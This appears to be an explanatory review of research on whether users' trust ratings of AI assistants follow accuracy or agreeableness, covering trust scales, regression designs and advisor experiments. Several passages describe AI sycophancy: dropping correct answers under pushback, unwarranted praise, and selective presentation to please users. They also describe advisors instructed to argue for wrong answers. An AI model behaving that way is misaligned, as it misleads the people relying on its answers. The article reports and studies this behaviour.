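# Do users' trust ratings of AI assistants follow reliability or agreeableness?

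## What would it mean for a trust rating to track reliability?

A trust rating is a person's report, on a numbered scale, of how much they trust an AI assistant or one of its answers. Developers use such ratings to compare products and to train new ones, and analysts cite them to explain why firms are slow to adopt AI. All of these uses assume that a high rating means the assistant's answers tend to be right. But users might also rate an assistant highly because of its manner or because it took their side.

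These influences are hard to tell apart when the user can't check the answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, built their experiments around such questions. They wrote 30 deliberately hard questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two options and one correct answer. A group of 90 undergraduates got 47% right, slightly below chance, although their average confidence was 64%. In the main experiments, each participant answered the questions, discussed five of them with an advisor (usually a language model) that argued for one of the options, answered again, and then rated the advisor.

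Suppose such a participant picks option A, the assistant also argues fluently for A, and nobody tells her which option is correct. If a researcher then asks how much she trusts the assistant, she can draw on its tone, its agreement with her, and her own opinion of the question, which is about as likely to be right as a coin toss. When participants weren't told the correct option, assistants that were always right persuaded them about as often as assistants that were always wrong.

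### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Research on trust in machines borrowed much of its vocabulary from research on trust between people. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about colleagues and managers, defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to them, and may be unable to monitor or control the other. Trust in this sense requires vulnerability. An employee can cooperate with a colleague she distrusts if a manager will punish any foul play, because she then risks nothing. Trust also requires more than predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody wants to bring him any. An assistant that always agrees with its user is predictable in much the same way.

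Trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability (skill in a specific domain), benevolence (wanting to do good to the trusting party) and integrity (holding to principles that the trusting party accepts). For AI assistants, the corresponding beliefs can be grouped into performance trust (the belief that an assistant is capable, dependable and consistent) and moral trust (the belief that it is truthful, well-meaning and has integrity). Flattery might raise one without changing the other, so a single question about "trust" may mix two different reactions. People also have a general disposition to trust that persists across situations, so two users can give the same assistant a 3 and a 6 without disagreeing about anything it did.

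The 1995 definition presumes a trustee whom people perceive as acting of its own will, which fits a manager better than an autopilot. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, adapted the idea to machines. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour. Beliefs shape attitudes, which shape intentions, but people can act on their intentions only when circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

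Reliance on an AI assistant means what the user does with an answer, such as adopting it, acting on it or leaving it unchecked. A student with ten minutes to a deadline may paste in an answer she only half believes. Her behaviour would then show reliance while her rating showed only partial trust, and both measurements would be sound.

Accuracy is the share of an assistant's answers that are correct. Reliability is how dependably it is accurate across the questions a user asks it. An assistant with 85% accuracy on a public test may be much less reliable for someone who asks mostly about local tax law. Model calibration is the match between the confidence an assistant states and how often it is right at that confidence. For example, nine in ten of the answers it calls "90% certain" should be correct. Trust calibration is the match between a user's trust and the assistant's reliability. A user's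 trust can be badly calibrated even if the assistant has perfect model calibration, for instance if the user skips over every "I am not sure".

Lee and See took up trust calibration because people had trusted automation both too much and too little. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, and this disuse threatened the machines' potential benefits.

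### Right on average, or right answer by answer

Lee and See describe how well trust matches a machine in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches the machine's capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes degrees of capability, so someone who trusts a poor machine almost as much as an excellent one has low resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or only to the system as a whole.

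A trust rating of an AI assistant can therefore track reliability in two senses. A user's trust can be right on average, high for an assistant that is usually correct and low for one that is not. It can also distinguish between an assistant's answers, so that it is higher for correct ones than for wrong ones. Neither guarantees the other. If an assistant gets 70 of 100 questions right, a user who gives every answer a 70% chance of being correct is exactly right on average, but her ratings can't help her find the 30 errors. Another user, who gives 90% to each correct answer and 60% to each wrong one, trusts the assistant too much, since his average is 81%, but he could find every error by rechecking the answers he rated at 60%. A firm choosing between two assistants needs average ratings that put them in the right order, while a doctor deciding which answer to look up needs ratings that separate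 correct answers from wrong ones.

These invented users state percentages, which a researcher can compare directly with accuracy. Many trust ratings are instead points on a scale, and a 5 out of 7 has no set equivalent in accuracy. A researcher can use such ratings to see whether trust rises and falls with reliability, across assistants or across answers, but can hardly tell from them whether the level of trust is correct.

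A trust rating can match an assistant's reliability, even perfectly, without being caused by it. For example, a user who gives every assistant a 5 will look well calibrated whenever she rates one that deserves a 5. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) restates a stricter requirement from earlier literature, that trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it.

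Benk and Sokol also object that the idea presupposes an oracle, some source that can identify which outputs are correct, and a benchmark that stays fixed while the user and assistant interact. In their example, an AI tool correctly identifies the shorter of two paths for a hiker. He takes it, finds no trees to shelter him from a storm, slips and injures his head. The recommendation was accurate, but that doesn't settle whether taking the path was a good decision. In other cases, the conversation with the tool may change what the user wants. Benk and Sokol conclude that researchers have applied trust calibration well beyond the tightly specified problems it was made for.

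That seems right for a question such as whether to leave a job, which may have no correct answer. The concept still applies to factual questions. But the objection does mean that evidence on trust ratings comes from two kinds of studies, those in which researchers can score the assistant's accuracy and those in which they can observe only whether it sided with the user.

### What counts as sycophancy

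Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or merits support. Agreeing with a user who is right is therefore not sycophancy. Factual sycophancy is giving way to the user on a claim with a known answer, either when the user states something false or when they dispute something true. Social sycophancy is affirming the user's actions or self-image, often where no answer is provably right, as when an assistant assures someone that they behaved well in a quarrel with a flatmate. In such cases researchers need another standard for comparison, such as how a large group of other people judge the same quarrel.

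Studies of "sycophancy" can be about quite different things. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with open capitulation on verifiable claims, 12 with overt praise of the user's character or abilities, and 11 with overt validation of the user's emotions (a paper could fall under several headings). They also note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which tests whether a model gives in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests for validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing.

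Ye and colleagues then surveyed 106 experts, each with at least one paper on sycophancy or a closely related topic. Of these, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. (The figure comes from people who chose to work on this or something near it, 84% of them academics, so it is no guide to opinion in the wider field.) There was much less unity about what the problem consists of. Each expert rated 24 behaviours from −3, highly non-sycophantic, to +3, highly sycophantic. A selection:

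| Behaviour of the model | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes from a correct to an incorrect position after pushback | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Presents information selectively to support the user's opinion | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| Gives the user unwarranted praise | 1.74 | 1.35 |
| Affirms the user's feelings whether or not that is appropriate | 1.40 | 1.52 |
| Omits feedback that could hurt the user's feelings | 0.39 | 1.67 |
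| Uses language that conveys deference | 0.21 | 1.41 |
| Expresses excitement in engaging with the user | −0.16 | 1.27 |
| Has a generally positive tone not aimed at the user | −0.64 | 1.34 |

Experts rated behaviours concerning the user's positions as sycophantic whether they were overt or subtle (mean ratings of 1.13 and 1.20). For behaviours concerning the user as a person, overt forms averaged 1.15, but subtle ones averaged 0.14, close to neutral. The evidence for this contrast is moderate, since it was significant in the main analysis (p = .027) but not when the researchers counted all negative ratings as zero (p = .108).

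Individual experts differed a good deal. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, meaning that less than a fifth of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the behaviours. The average over all 106 experts was very stable (0.960), but averaging over that many people will steady almost any set of judgements. Some of the disagreement is probably about the scale. Ratings for correcting errors in the user's input had one of the widest spreads, with a standard deviation of 2.1, yet it is unlikely that many of these experts think correcting an error is sycophantic. Five respondents also reported afterwards that they had been unsure what the negative end meant. The split over deference and withheld criticism is harder to explain by confusion about the scale.

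Two experiments on trust ratings could get different results just because one experimenter made the assistant sycophantic by having it endorse wrong answers and the other by having it open with a compliment. In the survey, 74.5% of the experts also agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses, but this is an opinion that experimenters studying trust still have to test.

### Separating correctness from agreement

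Where a correct answer exists, a small regression model makes the question precise. For each answer a user rates, let $C$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $A$ be 1 if it agrees with the answer the user had already given and 0 if it does not. The rating $R$ is then

$$R = b_0 + b_1 C + b_2 A + b_3 (C \times A) + e$$

where $e$ stands for everything else that moves ratings, including the user's general readiness to trust.

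The constant $b_0$ is the average rating of wrong answers that contradict the user. The coefficient $b_1$ is the correctness effect among answers that contradict her, or how much more she trusts a correct one than a wrong one. The coefficient $b_2$ is the agreement effect among wrong answers, or how much more she trusts one that matches her own answer than one that does not. The interaction $b_3$ is how much the correctness effect changes when the answer agrees with her. It is also how much the agreement effect changes when the answer is correct. The correctness effect is therefore $b_1 + b_3$ among agreeing answers, and the agreement effect is $b_2 + b_3$ among correct answers.

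If ratings followed correctness alone, $b_1$ would be positive and $b_2$ and $b_3$ would be zero. If they followed agreement alone, only $b_2$ would be positive. A positive $b_1$ with a negative $b_3$ of about the same size would fit a user who examines an answer when it contradicts her and accepts it without examining it when it does not.

Now suppose a user rates answers to two-option questions by agreement alone, giving a 5 to every answer that agrees with hers and a 2 to every answer that does not. In the model, $b_0 = 2$, $b_2 = 3$, and the other two coefficients are zero. She is right 70% of the time, independently of whether the assistant is. With only two options, a correct answer agrees with her exactly when she is right, and a wrong answer agrees with her exactly when she is wrong. Correct answers therefore average 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1, and wrong answers average 0.3 × 5 + 0.7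 × 2 = 2.9.

A researcher who recorded only ratings and correctness would find a gap of 1.2 points and might well conclude that she can tell good answers from bad. In general, if she is right with probability $p$, the gap is $3(2p - 1)$, so it depends on her own knowledge and on nothing the assistant does:

| How often the user is right | Mean rating of correct answers | Mean rating of wrong answers |
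|---|---|---|
| 88% | 4.64 | 2.36 |
| 70% | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| 50% | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 30% | 2.90 | 4.10 |
| 19% | 2.57 | 4.43 |

The top and bottom rows are more realistic than they look. In the preliminary test by Jones and colleagues, 88% of the students answered the easiest question correctly and 19% the hardest. The same habit of rating would look like good judgement on the easiest question and perverse judgement on the hardest.

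She would also seem to track reliability on average. If she is right 70% of the time and uses an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the two agree on 66% of questions and her mean rating is 3.98. With an assistant that is right 60% of the time, they agree on 54% and her mean rating is 3.62. But an assistant that repeats her own answers gets a 5 every time, higher than either of the others, even though it is right only 70% of the time.

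Accuracy and user approval can diverge, though real users don't simply reward agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), the version of an assistant that best resisted pressure to drop correct answers received lower trust ratings than the baseline, but deliberately sycophantic versions were not rated significantly higher than the baseline.

A user who cannot check an assistant's answers can have a good reason, not just vanity, to trust the ones she agrees with more. If she and the assistant are each right 70% of the time, independently, an answer they agree on has about an 84% chance of being correct, while the assistant's answer is correct only half the time when they disagree. This reason disappears when her own accuracy falls to 50%, and below that, agreement is evidence against the answer. But people may not know how accurate they are. The students who were right 47% of the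 time were 64% confident on average, so many of them would have taken agreement as evidence for the assistant's answer when it was, if anything, slight evidence against it. To show that agreement raises trust more than it should, a researcher needs to know how often the users were right, or to give them some way to check the answer.

A correlation between ratings and accuracy can therefore come from agreement alone, so experiments have to vary correctness and agreement separately. On a two-option question, once the user has answered, whether the assistant is right determines whether it agrees. Covering all four combinations of correctness and agreement therefore requires some questions that the user got right and some that the user got wrong. Jones and colleagues drew two of each participant's first four discussion questions from those the participant had answered correctly. With the other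 two drawn from the participant's errors, an assistant that is always right and one that is always wrong each agree with the participant twice, and someone who rates on agreement alone would give them the same average rating.

Another problem with two-option questions is that $C$ and $A$ are equal exactly when the user was right. The interaction $b_3$ therefore also includes anything that makes users give higher ratings on questions they know, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ shift to compensate. Averaging each effect over both values of the other variable removes this influence, giving $b_1 + b_3/2$ for correctness and $b_2 + b_3/2$ for agreement. Adding a third option to each question also weakens the link, because the assistant can then contradict a mistaken user and still be wrong.

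## What do trust questionnaires measure, and do they predict behaviour?

There is no standard questionnaire for trust in machines. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) cites a 2021 review that found 30 scales, as well as many single questions that researchers had written for their own studies. A rating of 5 out of 7 may therefore measure different things in different studies.

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, laid the groundwork for the most widely used scale in a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and published the journal version in 2000. Madsen and Gregor presented the Human-Computer Trust scale in the same year, and Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, reprint its items. Körber's scale of 2019, whose items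 appear in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), also covers the people who built the system. (The database collects questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction.)

Two more recent scales measure trust in AI specifically. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, used the Trust in AI scale by Choung and colleagues. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, built the Trust-In-LLMs Index for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT.

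| Scale | Items | An item about performance | An item about something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | 12 | "I am confident in the system" | "The system is deceptive" |
| Human-Computer Trust | 25 | "The system performs reliably" | "I feel a sense of attachment to using the system" |
| Körber's Trust in Automation | 19 | "The system works reliably" | "The developers are trustworthy" |
| Trust in AI (Choung and colleagues) | 11 | "[It] is likely reliable" | "[It] likely cares about our well-being" |
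| Trust-In-LLMs Index | 6 | "I can rely on LLMs not to make my job more difficult…" | "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people" |

### The Jian scale and its scores

The Jian scale has 12 statements, seven expressing trust and five expressing distrust, which respondents rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because answers to the two groups of statements had an almost perfect negative correlation of about −.95. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) tested this for AI systems by analysing which answers rise and fall together. It found that a model with separate trust and distrust scores fitted much better than one with a single score.

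A user may find an assistant competent and still suspect that it flatters her. Averaging all 12 questionnaire items gives her a middling score, much like that of a user with no opinion. Part of the difference between her answers to the trust and distrust items may come from wording, though, because people often answer negatively phrased items alike regardless of content. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* leaves open how trust and distrust are related in theory.

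The level of the scores is also doubtful. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, tested whether the questionnaire itself biases people's answers and found that it is skewed towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. The questionnaire has more trust items than distrust items, but this could explain only a little of such a skew. Someone who answers 5 to everything averages 4.17 once the researcher has reversed the distrust items, barely above the midpoint of 4. Whatever the cause of the skew, it makes an average above the midpoint poor evidence that people trust a system. The skew matters less when comparing two assistants on the same scale, unless both sets of ratings are close to the top.

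Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database also criticise how Jian and colleagues developed the items. Jian and colleagues tested single words, but the final scale consists of statements, and they did not report how they got from one to the other. The word clusters behind the scale seem to match those for trust between humans, which may be why a questionnaire about machines includes an item on deception.

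Despite all this, the scale does respond to a system's qualities. In the first experiment of *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, 270 US adults read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan, or a medical diagnosis app. The system performed well in half of the descriptions and badly in the others. Trust was higher for the good performers by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations, depending on the application. (This measure, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.)

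A second experiment, with another 270 people, varied the system's integrity instead, and trust differed by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. So a rise in the overall score could mean that users think an assistant is either more competent or more honest. These participants also read about the system's performance in the description. The experiments show that people's ratings reflect reliability when they are told about it, which is easier than having to work it out from a conversation.

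### What the other scales add

The Human-Computer Trust scale has five parts: reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. Only the first two are mainly about how well the system works. The faith items include "When the system gives unusual advice I am confident that the advice is correct". Agreeing with this item is close to the willingness to be vulnerable in Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, but a high score could equally be a sign of overtrust. An assistant that always takes the user's side is predictable, so it could score well on understandability.

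Even an assistant that always makes the same mistake would satisfy one of the reliability items, which is about the system responding the same way under the same conditions. Swoopes and colleagues showed 19 people, mostly graduate students, either one or ten GPT-4 answers to the same question. The number of answers had no significant effect on their trust scores, though with so few people this is only weak evidence of no effect. But in interviews, several participants treated agreement between the answers as a sign of accuracy, and one said they wouldn't even check Google if the main answer stayed the same.

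One question was a puzzle about which of three girls has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family, so she can't have one, yet eight of the ten answers printed in the paper begin by naming her. Anyone who followed the majority would have been wrong. The participants given this puzzle noticed that the answers conflicted, and some concluded that the model was poor at logic.

The Trust-In-LLMs Index has less to do with accuracy than its name suggests. De Duro and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in the US, but 479 had never used an LLM, so the researchers worked out the scale's structure on 260 users and tested it on the other 261. The final scale has six items in two factors, "closeness with LLMs" and "reliance on LLMs". In the test group, the factors correlated at .94, so people high on one were nearly always high on the other. De Duro and colleagues keep them separate partly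 on theoretical grounds and partly because they relate differently to other traits. For example, only reliance correlated with cognitive flexibility, and that correlation was just .07.

They started with eight items and dropped two, including "LLMs perform the tasks mostly with competence and precision, without hallucinations" (hallucinations are things the model makes up). They call this item redundant, but their test for redundancy flagged none of the eight. The item's immediate problem was that it loaded about equally on both factors (.40 and .43). Of the six remaining items, the one on careless work is the closest to a question about accuracy.

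Another item, "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine", counts towards reliance, although someone who always keeps the last word presumably relies on the answers less. De Duro and colleagues suspect that people responded to the opening clause and paid little attention to the rest.

Users scored much higher than non-users on the index, 14.55 against 7.42 on a scale from 6 to 30. But one item is about investing plenty of time in improving one's prompts, and people who have never written a prompt are unlikely to agree with it. The gap is therefore weak evidence that experience builds trust or that distrust keeps non-users away.

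Single questions avoid some of these complications, and they are often the only practical choice. A researcher who wants to know whether users trust correct answers more than wrong ones needs a rating after every answer, and asking 12 questions each time would interrupt the conversation and might change it. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a three-item version of the Jian scale as a compromise. The wording of a single question matters a great deal. Swoopes and colleagues asked participants how far they trust LLMs to perform a task accurately or provide accurate information, which leaves less room for liking to influence the rating than "I trust this assistant" does.

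### How many kinds of trust do people distinguish?

Like Mayer and colleagues' account of trustworthiness, the Trust in AI scale starts by dividing trust into competence, benevolence and integrity. Liu and colleagues tested this division on 403 US adults. Benevolence and integrity correlated at .966 after adjusting for measurement error, so they shared about 93% of their variation. Each was more closely tied to the other than to the questionnaire items meant to measure it. Liu and colleagues merged the two into "human-like trust", as Choung and colleagues had done, and kept competence separate as "functionality trust".

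People may still be able to tell kindness from honesty. The participants had only read a paragraph about a newly released model and had not yet talked to it, so they had little basis for thinking it kind but dishonest. A user who discovers that an assistant praised an essay full of mistakes might well rate its kindness and honesty differently.

The experiment is better evidence than a factor analysis alone that human-like trust and functionality trust are distinct, because changing one detail affected only one of them. Liu and colleagues gave participants matching descriptions of a model, except that some said it was American and others said it was Chinese. Human-like trust was lower for the "Chinese" model (*d* = 0.26), while functionality trust was practically the same for both.

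### "Capable" and "considerate"

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust questionnaire separates performance trust, with items such as "capable" and "dependable", from moral trust, with items such as "considerate" and "has goodwill".

Suppose a user shows an assistant a weak business plan, it responds with warm encouragement, and she rates it 6 for "considerate". Her rating is reasonable, because encouragement is considerate in the ordinary sense of the word. But the researcher may then average her answers into one trust score. If her four performance ratings stay at 5 with a new version of the assistant while her four moral ratings rise from 4 to 6, her overall trust score rises from 4.5 to 5.5. A developer who sees only the average might conclude that users find the new version more reliable.

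Encouragement should not change her rating for "capable", because it is not evidence that the assistant gets things right. Agreement can be evidence of this when she has good reason to think her own answer is correct. Otherwise, a higher rating for "capable" suggests a halo effect, in which the assistant's pleasant manner has influenced her judgement of its competence. Experiments on agreeableness are therefore much more informative if they report performance ratings separately.

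### From ratings to reliance

Whether any of these ratings matter in practice depends on what people do. The simplest behavioural measure is switching, the share of disagreements in which the user gives up her own answer for the assistant's. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

$$W = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{a - x_0}$$

where $x_0$ is the user's first estimate, $a$ is the assistant's, and $x_1$ is the user's final estimate. Someone who expects a repair to cost £200, is told £300 and settles on £250 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Researchers can also record checking, such as whether the user opens a source or redoes a calculation before acting on an answer.

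Switching and the weight of advice can be measured only when the user and the assistant initially disagree. If the assistant repeats the user's answer, the user has nothing to switch to, and the denominator of $W$ is zero. Neither measure can therefore show whether people rely more on an assistant that agrees with them. To find that out, researchers need to measure whether users check the answer, or whether they become more confident and act on it sooner. A high switching rate isn't necessarily good, since users may be adopting wrong answers as readily as correct ones.

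The scale validations mostly test intentions. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, participants also rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". Models that included trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in these intentions for every application. In the experiment on performance, trust was the only significant predictor left in a model that also included the performance described and people's general tendency to trust machines.

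That is a very strong relationship, but both sets of answers came from the same people, minutes apart, about an imaginary system. Someone who had just called a system dependable would look inconsistent saying they wouldn't follow it. Participants also had nothing at stake, and no deadline or employer's rules to consider. Gutzwiller and colleagues caution that trust may not perfectly predict reliance on technology or compliance with alarms.

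Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour. After rating the model, their participants debated with it for three rounds, either on whether some government surveillance is necessary or on whether social media makes people stupid. Everyone actually talked to GPT-4o, which argued against the participant's position. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 was the extreme on the assistant's side, average opinions moved from 25.4 to 35.8. Treating the assistant's position as 100 gives a weight of advice of about 0.14.

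The "Chinese" label, which had lowered human-like trust, made no detectable difference to how far people's opinions shifted. Individual trust ratings also predicted these shifts inconsistently. Among people who debated surveillance with the "Chinese" model, those with higher functionality trust moved further towards its position (a standardised coefficient of .24), while those with higher human-like trust moved less (−.28). Among those who debated social media with the "American" model, neither kind of trust predicted the change. The differences between groups are tentative, and being persuaded of an opinion differs from adopting a factual answer. Still, the experiment shows that moral trust can fall without people becoming harder to persuade. Trust ratings and reliance can also differ on factual questions when users are not told the correct answer.

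Researchers often measure trust by reliance. Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts that researchers measure in largely the same way. In a typical study, the researcher varies how trustworthy an AI system is and counts how often users follow it. Some studies have linked that count to trust calibration and others to appropriate reliance.

Users who trust an assistant equally can easily behave differently. For example, one user correctly believes that an assistant is right 70% of the time. She can't check its answers and her own guesses are right half the time, so she follows it every time. Her trust is perfectly calibrated, but she adopts all its wrong answers. Her colleague has the same belief about the assistant, but his employer requires him to verify everything, so he adopts none of them. Measuring their trust by how often they follow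 the assistant would wrongly suggest that she trusts it much more than he does.

Benk and Sokol add that trusting an AI is only one way of handling uncertainty. People also follow rules, keep to routines or take small steps that they can reverse, and any of these can produce or prevent reliance with little trust involved. Researchers need to measure trust and reliance separately, because if they infer trust from reliance, they can't test whether trust predicts reliance.

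### Do people notice sycophancy?

People who trust a sycophantic assistant may not have noticed the sycophancy, or may have noticed it and not minded. Trust questionnaires can't distinguish these cases. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents eight items for rating sycophancy when no answer is provably right. Three concern uncritical agreement (such as "Supported A's viewpoint", where A is the user), three obsequiousness ("Showed excessive flattery"), and two excitement ("Appeared excited to engage with A").

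In the study that established the scale, 291 people each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot about a personal or moral matter. The chatbot had instructions either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user's view. Readers gave the flattering version an average sycophancy score of 4.09 out of 5 and the challenging one 2.70, a very large difference (*d* = 2.32). The difference was also large in a second sample of 295 people who read other conversations (*d* = 1.57). So outside readers can easily tell flattery from open challenge, but ordinary assistants may do neither.

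The agreement items also don't distinguish deserved from undeserved support, so a chatbot that backs a user who is plainly right would score high on them. Rehani and colleagues dropped their sincerity items, which had caused statistical problems, even though several dictionary definitions make insincerity part of sycophancy.

The readers also rated their trust in the chatbot, on three items from the Jian scale:

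| Part of the sycophancy scale | Correlation with trust, first sample | Correlation with trust, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −.01 | .02 |
| Obsequiousness | −.26 | −.34 |
| Excitement | .24 | .25 |
| Overall score | −.08 | −.11 |

Readers trusted a chatbot less when it seemed to grovel and more when it seemed enthusiastic, while agreement made no difference. These differences don't show in the overall score, which suggests that sycophancy hardly matters for trust. Enthusiasm is also the component that least clearly counts as sycophancy, since the experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues rated it as close to neutral. Readers who found a chatbot more enthusiastic also thought its information was better (a correlation of .26 in both samples). That could be a halo effect, or the better conversations may also have been livelier.

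All of these people were reading someone else's conversation. Rehani and colleagues point out that sycophancy may be harder to notice for the person receiving it, who already thinks what she said makes sense and may take the chatbot's agreement as a reasonable response.

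## Does trust rise and fall with an assistant's accuracy?

People adjust their trust in a machine to its accuracy when somebody tells them how it has performed. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 online workers read descriptions of 40 speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. After each prediction, the worker saw a model's prediction and could switch to it. Some workers read at the start that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, while others read nothing about its accuracy. Halfway through, each worker saw their own score and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

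At the end, the workers rated from 1 to 10 how much they had trusted the model before and after that screen, so the first rating was a recollection. The stated accuracy accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings for the first half, but less than 1% for the second. In a later experiment with 1,042 workers, the model got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates right and then made the same predictions for everyone. Workers' trust in the second half depended on the model's accuracy on those 20 dates, whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

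The workers seem to have compared the model mainly with themselves. In the first experiment, only 3.4% of them matched or beat the model in the first half. After the feedback screen, every group followed the model more often, even the workers who had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. The one exception came in a second experiment, when a model with a stated accuracy of 90% scored only 55%. Even workers who had scored lower than the model didn't trust it more.

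Other early results are more mixed. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that people trusted a machine's predictions more when given any accuracy figure, even 50%, than when given none. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people moved further towards a classifier's answers the more accurate it was, and accuracy mattered more than whether its explanations were faithful. But *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) detected no effect on trust ratings when an image-detection system became more or less accurate. Having to correct the system's output did lower trust.

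These systems gave predictions but could not discuss them with users. An assistant can defend a wrong answer in fluent prose, which might make its accuracy harder to judge, but a conversation also gives the user more chances to notice its mistakes.

### Five conversations with an advisor

Jones and colleagues tested which of these happens. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered the 30 two-option questions and then discussed five of them with "an advisor", which was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The first four conversations were about questions the student had answered confidently. The advisor argued for the correct answer in all four, two or none of them, depending on the student's group. In every group, the advisor agreed with the student on two of the four questions, so any difference in how the groups rated their advisors had to come from correctness or from something that goes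 with it, such as better arguments.

The fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about, and the advisor always argued against the student's answer. Jones and colleagues counted how often students switched to the advisor's answer. Unsure students might switch without any persuasion, so they set a chance rate of $(1-c)/2$, where $c$ is the student's confidence from 0 to 1. Average confidence on these questions was 21%, so the chance rate was about 40%.

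After each conversation, the students saw the correct answer (ground-truth feedback). A second experiment, with 128 other students, was identical except that they never saw the correct answers.

At the end of each experiment, the students used scales from 1 to 7 to rate how likely they would be to follow the advisor's recommendations in a real situation and how often the advisor had said something wrong. Jones and colleagues label the first rating "reliable".

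| Advisor's record in the first four conversations | Feedback | Adopted its final answer | Would follow its advice | How often it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | 95% | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Right half the time | Yes | 80% | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Always wrong | Yes | 61% | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Always right | No | 90% | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Right half the time | No | 88% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Always wrong | No | 89% | 3.9 | 4.0 |

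With feedback, students rated the advisor that was always wrong 1.6 points below the one that was always right. But the advisor that was right half the time scored 3.9, almost as high as the perfect one. The students knew it had made more mistakes, since they rated it 4.6 for how often it was wrong, against 3.0 for the perfect advisor. They didn't seem to think this was much reason not to follow it.

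Without feedback, the gap between the best and worst advisors shrank to 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. With only 35 to 50 students in each group, the experiment can't rule out a modest effect of accuracy on these ratings. Students did notice that the advisor that was always right made fewer errors than the other two, but they saw no difference between the one that was wrong half the time and the one that was wrong every time.

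The students' reliance on the advisor tracked its accuracy even less closely than their trust ratings did. Without feedback, the advisor's record had almost no effect on how often students adopted its final answer. With feedback, 61% still adopted the final answer of an advisor that had been wrong four times out of four, although the students had given it a low rating. On a two-option question, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the user can pick the other option. Here the other option was the student's own answer, so the students only had to keep it.

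### Why the students didn't learn without feedback

True arguments persuaded the students more often than false ones. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the second experiment, the one that was always right persuaded them 83% of the time and the one that was always wrong 53% of the time. The gap was present in the first conversation, before the advisor had a track record, and it did not grow. So students who had resisted some of the false arguments still trusted the same advisor on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

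The more confident participants were in their own answers, the more persuasive true claims were relative to false ones. The researchers pooled conversations from all four of their experiments in which the truth of the advisor's claim was independent of the advisor's record. When participants were 50% confident, true claims were only about one percentage point more persuasive than false ones. At 90% confidence the difference was about 17 points, mostly because participants with correct answers became harder to talk out of them as their confidence rose. But participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

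Some earlier research found that people can learn without feedback how good an advisor is. Jones and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pescetelli and Yeung, in which people came to trust advisors who confidently agreed with them. Such agreement is a useful clue only for people who are usually right themselves, and Jones and colleagues removed it by balancing agreement. Users have this clue in ordinary life, so they may judge assistants better on subjects they know well than the students in this study did.

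### A replication with random assignment

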